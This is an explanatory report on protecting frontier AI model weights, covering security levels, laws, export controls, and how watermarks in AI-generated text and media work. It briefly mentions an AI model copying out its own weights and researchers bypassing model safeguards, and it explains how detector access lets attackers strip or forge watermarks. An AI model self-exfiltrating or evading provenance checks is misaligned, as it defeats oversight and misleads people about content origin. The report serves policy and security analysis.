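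It may also be hard to train a model across several sites. Chips at different sites would normally exchange large amounts of data over a network, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even two encryption devices in a row could protect that connection against an attack by a state. If the data has to be carried on disks instead, training across distant sites might be impossible or need quite different methods.

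The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, but that may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors without human help. The task force itself says on its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that SL5 will probably not arrive before automated AI research unless something changes.

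Companies may need government help to meet some of the requirements. Vetting is the clearest case, because a private company can check references and public records but lacks the powers of a government clearance investigation. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies might need classified contracts, arrangements to share information, or new laws. Governments could also give companies access to stronger encryption equipment and to trusted chip manufacturers that normally do only government work.

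Some problems would remain even with that help. The draft requires companies to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but nobody can do this reliably against sophisticated attackers. This version also has no specific measures against an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out. Thiergart and colleagues consider this a distinct form of insider threat and expect many of the same defences to help.

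### Where the companies stand

OpenAI and Anthropic are still well short of SL5. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security assessments that placed both companies at or below SL3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The ratings came from two people who knew the results and put the companies at level three or slightly below it (Georgakopoulos, 2026, *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the same report).

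Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considers that level far too low to protect against a state such as China.

According to Mehta, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. The admission about insiders is especially relevant because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, so a company can be well defended against outside criminals and still fall short of SL3.

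The ratings are less exact than they sound. RAND says that judging whether a real system meets its requirements is difficult and even controversial, and its experts did not fully agree on what SL3 should include. "Slightly below SL3" could mean a minor missing document or a serious weakness in protecting the weights. But the difference between SL3 and SL4 is large, and Anthropic's own statement supports the main conclusion that its defences are not strong enough against capable states.

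The assessments cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they provide little evidence of how well other developers protect closed models. RAND says that if a country's intelligence services have a history of using state power against organisations within its borders, companies there will find it much harder to keep their weights from those services.

### The cost, and whether it would be enough

Rosen told the *Financial Times* that to improve security, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could delay the development of new models.

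At SL4, RAND recommends a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the code that handles access to the weights. It also recommends letting the security team veto decisions about products and the working environment, even if the business suffers. The draft SL5 standard bars anyone from writing and running code interactively inside a weight enclave. A researcher studying a model's inner workings would have to get each program tested and signed before running it there, so these rules could slow safety research as well as other work.

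A company that accepts these delays may lose customers and researchers to rivals that do not. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to help by sharing specialist expertise and classified threat assessments. Requirements that applied to every leading company would at least reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, though they might not cover foreign competitors.

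A company could also pay these costs and still lose its weights. RAND's experts disagreed deeply about this. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. At the other, some said no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND itself believed that ordinary commercial products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, but that purpose-built systems might. It left out measures that would need new research or were not known to be feasible.

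The pessimists may be right about the strongest attacks, and no public test could prove them wrong. SL4 would still be valuable, because it would force a state to use one of its rare top-priority operations on the weights instead of on another of its most important targets. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, so a state that wants their weights may not have to make that choice.

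## What do laws and company policies require on weight security, and can anyone check?

By December 2026 both the EU and California had rules in force on protecting weights, but neither requires a company to reach a particular level on RAND's scale. Companies largely set their own security goals, and most of the evidence on whether they meet them is confidential.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers to protect the most advanced general-purpose models with "adequate" cybersecurity, but doesn't define the word. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, gives the detail. The code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

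Companies that sign the chapter commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure". Each writes a Security Goal naming the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and outside criminals. The chapter describes the outsiders as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. This is almost exactly RAND's OC3 class, so a company that met the goal would be near SL3. The chapter does not name foreign states, but a company must also consider "other expected threat actors", which for a leading developer should include spies.

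The chapter then lists security measures. Companies are to keep a register of every device that stores weights, encrypt the weights, run background checks, limit how fast data can leave through the software that uses the model, and use confidential computing "as appropriate". A company can replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective.

The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The chapter's drafters assumed that this part of the law would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. But an exemption ends the security commitment for a model once someone has published the weights of a more capable one. If open models are only two to five months behind closed ones, as Hugging Face estimated in autumn 2026, a company that stops improving a closed model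 could be free of the commitment within half a year.

A company that discovers or reasonably suspects a theft of model weights has five days to report it to the EU's AI Office, even if nobody has been hurt. The same duty applies if a model copies out its own weights. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models, order recalls and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers can't bring back a stolen file, so they are useful mainly because they give companies a reason to prevent the theft.

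### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

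SB 53 doesn't specify which attackers a company must defend against or which security measures it must use, so a company could comply by publishing a modest plan. But the company must then follow that plan, and it breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about doing so. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Because the law makes these voluntary promises enforceable, a cautious company has a reason to promise less.

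The reporting duty is narrow because a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The company then has 15 days to report it to the state, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a spy agency stole a model and used it secretly without injuring anyone, the company would not have to tell California. Even after an injury, somebody would have to connect the injury to the stolen copy.

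The threshold will also cover less over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that took 10²⁶ operations can be matched two years later with

10²⁶ × 2^(−24/8) = 1.25 × 10²⁵.

That is far below California's threshold but above the EU's. SB 53 provides for the problem by requiring a state department to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

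New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue but exempts academic institutions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Earlier drafts required third-party audits, but lawmakers dropped the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

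### Export controls

US export law can restrict what leaves the country and what foreign nationals receive inside it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress. The requirement applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Companies would also have had to meet strict security conditions to store the weights of the most advanced US models abroad.

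Companies never had to comply with the rule, which the department announced in May 2025 that it would drop. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it on November 19, 2026. The repeal also removed the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

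Between those two dates, the department briefly imposed a much broader control on Anthropic alone. On June 12, 2026, it sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could access its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could access their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

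Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. On June 30 it told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

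Officials sent the letter because they were worried about what customers could do with models that stayed on Anthropic's servers, not because of a theft. Mayer Brown considers it new for the department to claim control over a model as such, since the January 2025 rule had covered only weights. The department also treated remote use as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The United States has claimed a disputed power over who may use a closed model, but it has no export category for weights.

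### What the companies promise

Company policies are more specific than these laws about when security has to improve. Each sets capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger protection.

In 2025 Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels from RAND's scale: SL2 for a model that could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two thresholds, High and Critical. It required OpenAI to have security controls in place before releasing a High model, such as one that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. For a Critical model, it also required safeguards during development.

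Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used its own scale of AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 applied to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, and its security standard was meant to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking. For much the same danger, Google recommended a level meant to stop individual professionals, while Anthropic aimed to stop organised groups. A thief who can choose between two models with similar abilities only has to defeat the weaker security.

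Anthropic changed the wording of its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, about a week before Claude Opus 4 became the first model under the standard. The earlier text covered employees in general, but the revision excluded "sophisticated insiders", including people who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard. It was unclear how many employees fell into the excluded group. Greenblatt also argued that such a policy loses much of its value if a company can relax it just before it has to comply. Anthropic called the change minor and said it would still guard against most insider risk and strengthen these protections as it prepared for ASL-4.

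Anthropic's position is defensible on engineering grounds, because people who need access to do their jobs are the hardest insiders to stop. But they are also the insiders most able to steal the weights, so excluding them removes much of the protection that "employees" seemed to imply. Anthropic's August 2026 admission about sophisticated insiders shows that the gap persisted. Anthropic has signed the EU code, which counts senior members of a research team as possible insider threats, so it cannot leave such people out of its Security Goal. The Commission is responsible for judging whether its protection against them is "adequate".

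### How an outsider could check

An auditor can read a company's security policies, inspect its settings and interview its staff. This is a good way to find gaps in controls, such as a server missing from the register. But an audit needs a standard to measure against, and RAND did not write its security levels for certification. An audit also describes the company only as it was on the day of the visit.

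In a penetration test, hired experts try to break in. A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is weaker evidence. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest chance of success per attempt that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If ten test attacks all fail, the chance that an attack succeeds could still be up to 26% per attempt, and after thirty failures it could still be up to about 10%. The testers also have to be as capable as the attackers they imitate. A realistic imitation of the EU's model attacker would take ten professionals several months and cost up to €1 million, which a large developer can afford. Nobody will spend a billion dollars on a test that imitates a major state's top operations. Testers can save time by starting with an ordinary employee's account, which also tests the defences against insiders.

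Outside evaluators see some of a company's security because they have to pass through it, but their job is to test what the model can do. The EU code requires independent evaluators for these tests in most cases, whereas it calls for outside validation of security only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company that trusts its own security team can therefore argue that it needs no outside security reviewer.

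Incident reports take little effort, but a company can report only what it notices. Employees are another source of information, and California's law protects certain employees who report dangers. An employee may know that everyone ignores a written rule, which an auditor could easily miss.

### Publishing evidence without helping thieves

A full account of a company's defences would help an attacker plan a theft, so the EU and California limit what the public sees. Under the EU code, the company sends the AI Office a report on each model describing all the security measures and how they meet the goal. It can black out only what national security law requires it to. If the company must publish a summary, it can leave out whatever would weaken its security.

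In California, companies can redact their published frameworks to protect cybersecurity or trade secrets. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymized yearly summary of these reports, but there are so few large developers that the summary may have to be very vague to avoid identifying them.

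The European arrangement depends on the regulator having enough experts to understand what it receives. When the code came out, its drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and pay technical staff far more than usual. The regulator's files are also valuable to thieves because they describe the defences of several leading companies.

Companies could publish some facts about their security at little risk. A company could say which class of attacker it has prepared for, who tested its defences, when, for how long and with what initial access. It could also say how many serious weaknesses remained unfixed after a deadline. None of this would show a thief where a weakness is. A poor result might still attract thieves, so it makes sense to delay publication to allow time for repairs. Assessors placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, but the public learned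 this because people who knew the results spoke to the *Financial Times*.

### Are weights the wrong thing to guard?

Training methods leak more easily than weights, so a rule that protects only weights may leave the more important asset unprotected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a company's know-how and conclude that cybersecurity measures alone are not enough to stop them.

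But the same RAND study treats weight security as part of protecting know-how. It proposes five security levels for know-how, and a company has to protect its weights suitably before adding the extra measures, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The extra measures mostly divide up knowledge so that few people know a complete method. At the top two levels, they also restrict travel, remote work and communication, which would disrupt research more than guarding a weights file does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its know-how.

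The objection is more serious when the thief is a state than when it is a criminal group. Criminal groups lack the chips and engineers to use stolen methods, so rules on weights address most of the danger from them. A state may have the chips and engineers, and the measures in the EU code and SB 53 do little to stop it from stealing methods. Trade-secret law covers methods but usually applies after the damage is done, as in the case of Linwei Ding.

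### Does strict security get in the way of safety research?

The EU code's requirements for weight security conflict to some extent with its requirements for evaluator access. Companies have to limit who can reach the weights directly and review all software with access to them. They also have to give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model's internal calculations and a version with few safeguards. Under the code, 20 working days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations, so a security review lasting several weeks could take longer than the evaluation.

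Most outside testing is compatible with strong security, because testers need only the model's answers. Strong security restricts interpretability researchers more, since RAND's limits on access rule out much of their usual software. That restriction is reasonable for the few most capable models, provided the company cannot use security as an excuse to turn away critical evaluators. A regulator could reduce that risk by setting a deadline for granting access.

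Badly designed restrictions can do unnecessary harm. The June 2026 letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees regardless of what they worked on, and exempting them took two weeks. RAND's approach restricts people according to what their work requires, and would have let more research continue.

### Does it concentrate power?

Guarding weights leaves a few companies in control of the most capable models, and a government that helps guard them gains influence over who else may use them. Events in June 2026 support this concern. The government let Mythos 5 return first to selected US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. At the government's request, another developer released new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

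The government never published the June 12 letter, and the order was unprecedented in breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Four members of Congress from both parties (2026) asked the Commerce Department what criteria it had used, who would decide when access could be restored, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. The head of the department's export office later testified that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reported.

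Weak security would not spread this power fairly, however. Those best able to steal a model are more likely to be intelligence agencies than universities or small businesses. A company can also protect its model's weights and still sell access to everyone. The danger comes mainly from unaccountable decisions about access, which lawmakers can address separately by requiring published criteria, a right of appeal and equal treatment of models with similar abilities. Such rules will matter more if companies try to reach SL5, because they will probably need the government to vet their staff and supply some of their equipment, and will then find it harder to refuse the government's informal requests.

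## How does a watermark in AI-generated content work?

To add an output watermark, a developer has to change the content in ways that nobody will notice. In a picture, the developer can slightly shift the colour of a million pixels. Text allows far fewer such changes, since readers notice a changed letter and a simple search finds hidden characters. Developers therefore hide text watermarks in the choice between words that would serve equally well.

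A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, a score l. The software turns the scores into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σ exp(lᵢ),

and picks a token at random according to them. After "The lecture was", a model might give "long" and "dull" about the same probability, and an ordinary random number generator settles which one appears. Watermarking lets a secret key influence that pick.

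### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple way to do this:

1. The software uses the previous token and a secret key to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token, then picks a token as usual.

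The lists change with the previous token, so the method does not favour any word throughout a text. The key has most influence where the model gives several words similar probabilities. Suppose two words are equally likely, only one is green, and δ is 2. The green word's probability rises from 50% to e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. But if a red word has a probability of 99.9% and the only alternative is green, the red word's probability falls only to about 99.3%.

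The detector doesn't need the model. Anyone with the key can recreate the green list for each token and count how many tokens are on it. A person who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens at about the rate γ. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give.

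Take a text of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, with γ = 0.5. Chance would give 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Chance alone would produce a score that high about once in 90,000 texts, using the usual bell-curve approximation. (Exact counting gives about once in 75,000.)

The signal can be much stronger than this. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens with a small open model, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of them scored above 4. Most of the rest were passages where few next tokens were likely, typically because the model was repeating human text it had memorised.

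The test assumes that each token is a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong for repetitive text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

### Screening a million texts

A detector that flagged every text scoring at least as high as the example would wrongly flag about 11 out of a million human-written texts. A cut-off score of 4 would raise that to about 32. Researchers and companies often report their results at a false positive rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 wrongly flagged texts.

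The table shows how much length matters. In every row, 65% of the tokens are green.

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Innocent texts per million scoring this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 39 | 2.3 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1,300 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 11 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 0.001 |

The false positive rate also differs from the chance that a flagged text has no watermark. Suppose that 10,000 of a million essays carry a watermark, and that a detector catches 80% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 8,000 marked essays and 9,900 unmarked ones, so more than half of the flagged essays have no watermark. A stricter cut-off would fix this but would miss more of the marked essays, especially short ones.

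Even these calculations may be too optimistic. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual guarantee on false positives is an average over all the keys a company might have chosen, but the company uses one key for everything. If 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average false positive rate is 1%, but a company with one of the bad keys has a rate of 10%. A key can be bad because common phrases happen to score highly under it.

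Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each of several methods, with the false positive rate set to 1%. They rebuilt OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, from its technical report. Its average rate stayed near 1%, but some keys went well above that. They also tested a detector for Google's SynthID-Text that takes its cut-off from a sample of unmarked text. It failed with every key on Python code, which was too different from the sample. The false positive rate exceeded 40% in the worst combinations of method, key and content. The companies don't publish their exact settings, so their own detectors may do better or worse.

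A company can correct for any method whose guarantee holds on average over keys by setting a stricter threshold. To aim for 1% overall, it could allow a 0.5% chance of having drawn a bad key and a 0.5% false positive rate with a good one. It would then flag a text only if the calculated probability of its score was below 0.5% × 0.5%, or 1 in 40,000. The example with 130 green tokens would still count as marked. Dao and colleagues say that this remedy doesn't work for detectors calibrated on sample texts, and recommend against using them where a false accusation would do serious harm.

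### Keeping the model's own probabilities

Green lists change the model's probabilities, which can make the writing slightly worse. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) contrasts them with "distortion-free" methods, which change only the source of the randomness and leave the probabilities as they were. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows where in pi the players started can recognise the game afterwards.

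The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the first scheme of this family in 2022. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token i a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 that looks random. The software then chooses the token with the largest value of

uᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

This is equivalent to choosing the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ. If uᵢ is uniformly random, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵢ. Event i comes first with probability pᵢ, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. The method is called Gumbel-max sampling, after the Gumbel distribution, which gives another way to write the same rule.

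To check a text, the detector recalculates u for each token and adds up −ln(1 − u). In unmarked text each term averages 1, so 200 tokens give a total of about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. In marked text the chosen tokens tend to have high values of u. If the model always had two equally likely options, each term would average 1.5 and the total would be about 300, about seven standard deviations above the unmarked average. If the model only ever had one possible token, it would choose that token whatever its u, and the total would stay near 200.

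The term "distortion-free" applies only to a single answer. With one fixed key, the same preceding words always lead to the same choice, so a user who asks a question several times gets answers that are more alike than usual. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that OpenAI's method addresses this by combining ideas from green lists and Aaronson's scheme. The method keeps a set amount of randomness that does not come from the key, which reduces repetition but also weakens the watermark's signal.

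### Tournaments in SynthID-Text

SynthID is a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind for text, images, audio and video. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced the text version, which uses a knockout tournament.

The software draws several candidate words from the model's probabilities and may draw a likely word more than once. The key and the preceding tokens, generally the last four according to *Watermarking* (2026), determine each word's score. The software compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score, and breaks ties at random. It repeats this with the winners, using new scores each round, until one word remains and goes into the text. A tournament with m rounds needs 2ᵐ candidates.

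In any match, both candidates are drawn from the same probabilities, and the scores give each an equal chance of winning. Averaged over possible keys, the winner therefore has the same distribution as a single draw. The detector recalculates the scores of the words in a text and checks whether their average is unusually high. If scores are 0 or 1 and the model has two equally likely words, the winner of a one-round tournament scores 1 about 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for unmarked text. More rounds provide more scores to check. SynthID-Text also has a "distortionary" mode that slightly reduces quality to strengthen the signal.

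Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content* describes how Google tested whether watermarking affects the quality of its Gemini chatbot's text. The company randomly sent users' prompts to either the normal model or a watermarked one and compared how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. It found no statistically significant difference across about 20 million responses. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

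This is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark, though it does not show how often the detector works. Google ran the test itself and reported only totals, which could hide a problem in a small category such as code. Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random number generator's starting value. On programming tasks, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's.

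### Short and predictable text

Every method described so far works only when the model has more than one plausible next word. After "2 + 2 =", a good model will write "4" whatever the key favours. Code, mathematics and factual answers contain many steps like this, as does proofreading, where nearly all the words come from the person who wrote the draft.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer text because the detection score, z, grows with the square root of the number of tokens, T, so doubling the score takes four times as much text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests also found higher detection rates in longer passages. At a false positive target of 1%, textGrain's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI described the rates for mathematics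 as "substantially lower".

Code is also hard to watermark. Nemecek and colleagues detected SynthID-Text's watermark in programs written by their open models at a rate little better than chance. A detection rate therefore means little unless the developer also gives the length and kind of text.

The EU's code of practice on marking asks providers to mark text longer than 200 tokens, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. That threshold is statistically sensible, but it leaves out most fake product reviews and social media posts.

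### Images, audio and video

A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains over three million colour values, so a watermark can spread a faint signal over far more places than it could in a paragraph of text. Developers can add the watermark at three stages.

A watermark can be added to a picture after it is generated. One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes to the finished picture's pixels, and another, the decoder, detects them. Developers usually train the two together, cropping and compressing the marked pictures before they reach the decoder, so that the encoder learns to make marks that survive such edits. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's system, which works this way. The system can mark pictures from any model because the encoder needs only the finished picture. The mark can also carry a short message, for example to distinguish one company's pictures from another's.

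A watermark can be added while an image is being generated. Many image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. The Tree-Ring method hides a pattern in the starting noise. To find it, the detector runs the process backwards from the finished picture, estimates the original noise and looks for the pattern. This requires access to a suitable model and much more computation than reading a watermark directly from the pixels.

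A watermark can be built into the decoder, the last part of many image models, which turns a compressed internal version of the picture into pixels. Meta's Stable Signature fine-tunes the decoder so that every picture it produces carries a fixed string of bits. This kind of watermark can survive the release of a model's weights.

If a mark consists of bits, the detector counts how many match the company's signature, much as it would count green tokens. If reading an unmarked picture gave random bits, the chance of matching at least 41 bits of a 48-bit signature would be about 1 in 3 million. However, bits read from real pictures are not random in this way. Pictures that look alike can produce similar bits, and if those happen to resemble the signature, the detector will wrongly flag many of them. Dao and colleagues found this kind of failure when they tested Stable Signature on screenshots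 of web pages.

Watermarks for audio and video work in similar ways. SynthID marks the waveform of a recording and the frames of a video, while Meta has developed AudioSeal for sound and VideoSeal for video. Like text, a clip has to be long enough for the watermark to be detected. OpenAI warns that its tool may fail to detect the watermark in a very short recording.

### Signed metadata and logs

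Provenance metadata stores information about a file's origin alongside the content, whereas a watermark is embedded in the content itself. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The software that makes a file writes a note recording which tool produced it and what edits followed. It also calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the note and the hash with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the note and whether the content has changed.

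C2PA metadata can hold much more information than a watermark, but it is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploads, format changes and screenshots can all remove it. A watermark in the pixels often survives these, so OpenAI uses both on its images. C2PA doesn't help with copied text, because pasting a paragraph into an email doesn't copy the file's metadata.

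A developer could also keep a log of everything its model produces, or short fingerprints of it, and compare doubtful items with the log. This needs no change to the output, and it can work for text that is too short or predictable to watermark. Storage is manageable, since 256-byte fingerprints of 180 billion items would take up about 46 terabytes. It is harder to find altered copies without too many chance matches, and to protect privacy, since the company would be keeping a record of what its users generated. A log also misses anything people make with a downloaded model on their own computers.

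### Who had adopted what by December 2026

The most widely used system for images, audio and video is SynthID. In October 2026 Google reported more than 180 billion marked items, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) reported over 100 billion in late May, so the total grew by roughly 600 million items a day. These figures don't measure how much AI-generated media has no mark.

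Nvidia was the first outside company to adopt SynthID. In May 2026, OpenAI, the voice company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao adopted it too. OpenAI began with images and extended the watermark to audio in July. Google's detector will cover Apple's models "soon", according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026).

Watermarks for text took longer to arrive. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. By then OpenAI had had working prototypes for about two years but had not released them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described by Willison (2024). OpenAI's worries included large numbers of false accusations and the effect on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI help with their writing. The companies changed their plans because of EU rules on marking AI content, which took effect on August 2, 2026.

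| Company | Text | Other media | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | SynthID | Public detector for images, audio and video |
| OpenAI | textGrain for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex; optional for developers worldwide | SynthID and C2PA on images; SynthID on audio | Public tool for images and audio; approved researchers and expert organisations for text |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | C2PA on supported files | Public tool for files; eligible organisations for text |

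Anthropic is also adding the mark to models it released before the rules took effect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six of these older models may not reliably mark text if a developer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words.

### Who holds the key

The company that runs the model normally holds the key, so each company's text detector recognises only that company's text. A teacher who wanted to check an essay would have to ask several companies, and a negative answer from all of them would not prove that a person wrote it. A positive answer indicates only that a model probably chose many of the words, which would also be true of a machine translation of the student's own essay.

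The key needs to stay secret because these text methods use the same key to add the mark and to detect it. Someone who has the key can work out which words to swap to remove the mark from a text, or which words to use to put the mark on a text the model never wrote. C2PA avoids this problem because the public key that checks a signature can't create one.

A company can let people use a detector without giving them the key, but this access still helps attackers. An attacker can submit a marked text, change a few words and try again until the detector no longer finds the mark. If the detector gives a score, the attacker can see whether each change helped. A yes-or-no answer reveals less, but enough attempts will still show which edits work. A forger can use the same method to edit unmarked text until the detector finds a mark.

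Google accepted some of this risk on October 7, 2026, when it opened its detector to everyone, as announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google bars bulk queries, which slows repeated testing. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) reports over a million detection requests a day across Google's services. That is roughly one check for every 600 newly marked items.

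Restricting access prevents outsiders from confirming that the watermark works or even that it is there. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by asking the model to copy out a number and then choose one of four fruits. If a key was influencing the choice, the preferred fruit should depend on the digits just before it.

The first ten versions of the test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1's text, although Anthropic says it marks that text. Desyatirikov showed on an open model how a test could miss a watermark. SynthID-Text skips the mark when the same few tokens recur, to avoid repetition. If the software also counts the tokens in the user's prompt, copying a number from the prompt switches the mark off in the text the test checks.

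A redesigned test used forty-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit. The probability that Fable chose its preferred fruit varied by 57 percentage points with that digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were not yet watermarked. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of about the same size. After Anthropic started watermarking those two Claude models, one of them showed a similar shift without any refusals, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

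Even an outsider who can use the detector cannot verify some claims about a watermark. For example, Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by checking which key matches, without adding anything to the text. Only an audit of how the company assigns its keys could rule this out.

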